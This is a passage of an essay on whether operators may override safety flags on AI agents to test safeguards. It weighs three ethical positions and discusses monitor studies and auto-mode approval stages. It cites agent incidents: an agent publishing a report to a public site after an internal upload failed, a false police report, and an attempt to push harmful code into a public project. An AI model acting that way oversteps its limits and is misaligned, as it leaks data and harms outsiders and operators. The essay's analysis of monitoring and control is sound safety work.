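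After an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, an agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Few experts would want to let the agent go ahead to see what happened. They might disagree about whether a particular file is secret, or whether a company server is a safe place for a password, but a reviewer can investigate both questions before anything is sent out. Anthropic treats sending code or secrets outside the organization as a "hard deny", which auto mode should never approve, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

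An operator can limit the damage from a leaked password by changing it, but can't take back a leaked list of patients. An operator can test whether its agents leak secrets by planting fake secrets.

Actions that affect outsiders include the false murder report to the Philadelphia police and the attempt to get harmful code accepted into a public project. There is no serious case for letting such actions run. Experts may disagree about whether a website belongs to the user's company, but somebody should find out before the agent does anything to it. Outsiders' losses also don't appear in the operator's accounts, so even an honest calculation by the operator would favour the experiment too much.

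### Three positions

One view is that an operator should never override a flag. The best argument for this is that the operator benefits from the holdout's result and also decides which commands are safe enough to include. It will sometimes misjudge them, and a small holdout probably won't reveal the worst mistakes. A fixed rule removes the temptation to include risky commands, and the operator can still test a lot with the safeguard on.

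In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) proposed testing agents on the open internet with a monitor that could stop them before they did anything irreversible. They tuned and tested the monitor on 1,965 recorded outputs from an early agent, AutoGPT. They checked 100 of these and found none unsafe, so they wrote 57 unsafe or irrelevant outputs by hand and mixed them in. The monitor caught 98% of the bad outputs, and 82% of its flags were correct. The test didn't require anyone to let a dangerous action run, but because the researchers wrote the dangerous examples themselves, it doesn't show how much damage the monitor would prevent.

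A flag is only a score above a chosen threshold, which is a problem for this position. Auto mode's second stage already overrides about 95% of the first stage's flags on ordinary work. If a company made its safeguard more sensitive tomorrow, the rule would forbid thousands of actions that ran safely today. The rule makes sense when a flag means that an action will probably hurt someone, but not when it means that the software's assessment is uncertain.

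Another view allows an override only if everyone who bears the risk has consented. This respects the user's right to risk her own work, and it rules out most leaks and every attack on a stranger without requiring an estimate of the harm. The operator also has to explain the experiment in terms that users would accept, which is a useful test of whether it is worth doing.

If a holdout requires the consent of everyone it could harm, an operator can't run one on a shared system, where it can't know beforehand whom to ask. The people who volunteer may also be the ones with good backups, so the holdout would understate what others would lose without the safeguard. Even with consent, a holdout isn't worthwhile if testing on a copy of the system would answer the question.

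On the third view, leaving a safeguard untested is the greater wrong. In the worked example, a company that refuses to test has a one in five chance of wasting $400,000 of its users' time every year. The drugs for extra heartbeats probably killed many more people before CAST tested them than during the trial. Manapat advised companies to decide, before switching on a model, how they will evaluate it.

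This is a strong argument for testing, but it supports a holdout only when no safer method would answer the question. The cardiologists had no safer method because they could not copy their patients. The argument is also weaker for the gravest harms, where almost any plausible chance of harm justifies the block, so no holdout result would change the decision. Someone who accepts this argument can therefore also accept a ban on releasing leaks and attacks.

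The three views then differ mainly about routine work and recoverable deletions. Someone who would never override a flag has to explain why a consenting user may not risk five minutes of her own time. Someone who holds either of the other views has to say who will check that a command is harmless, since the operator wants the data and the agent may be wrong about what can be undone.
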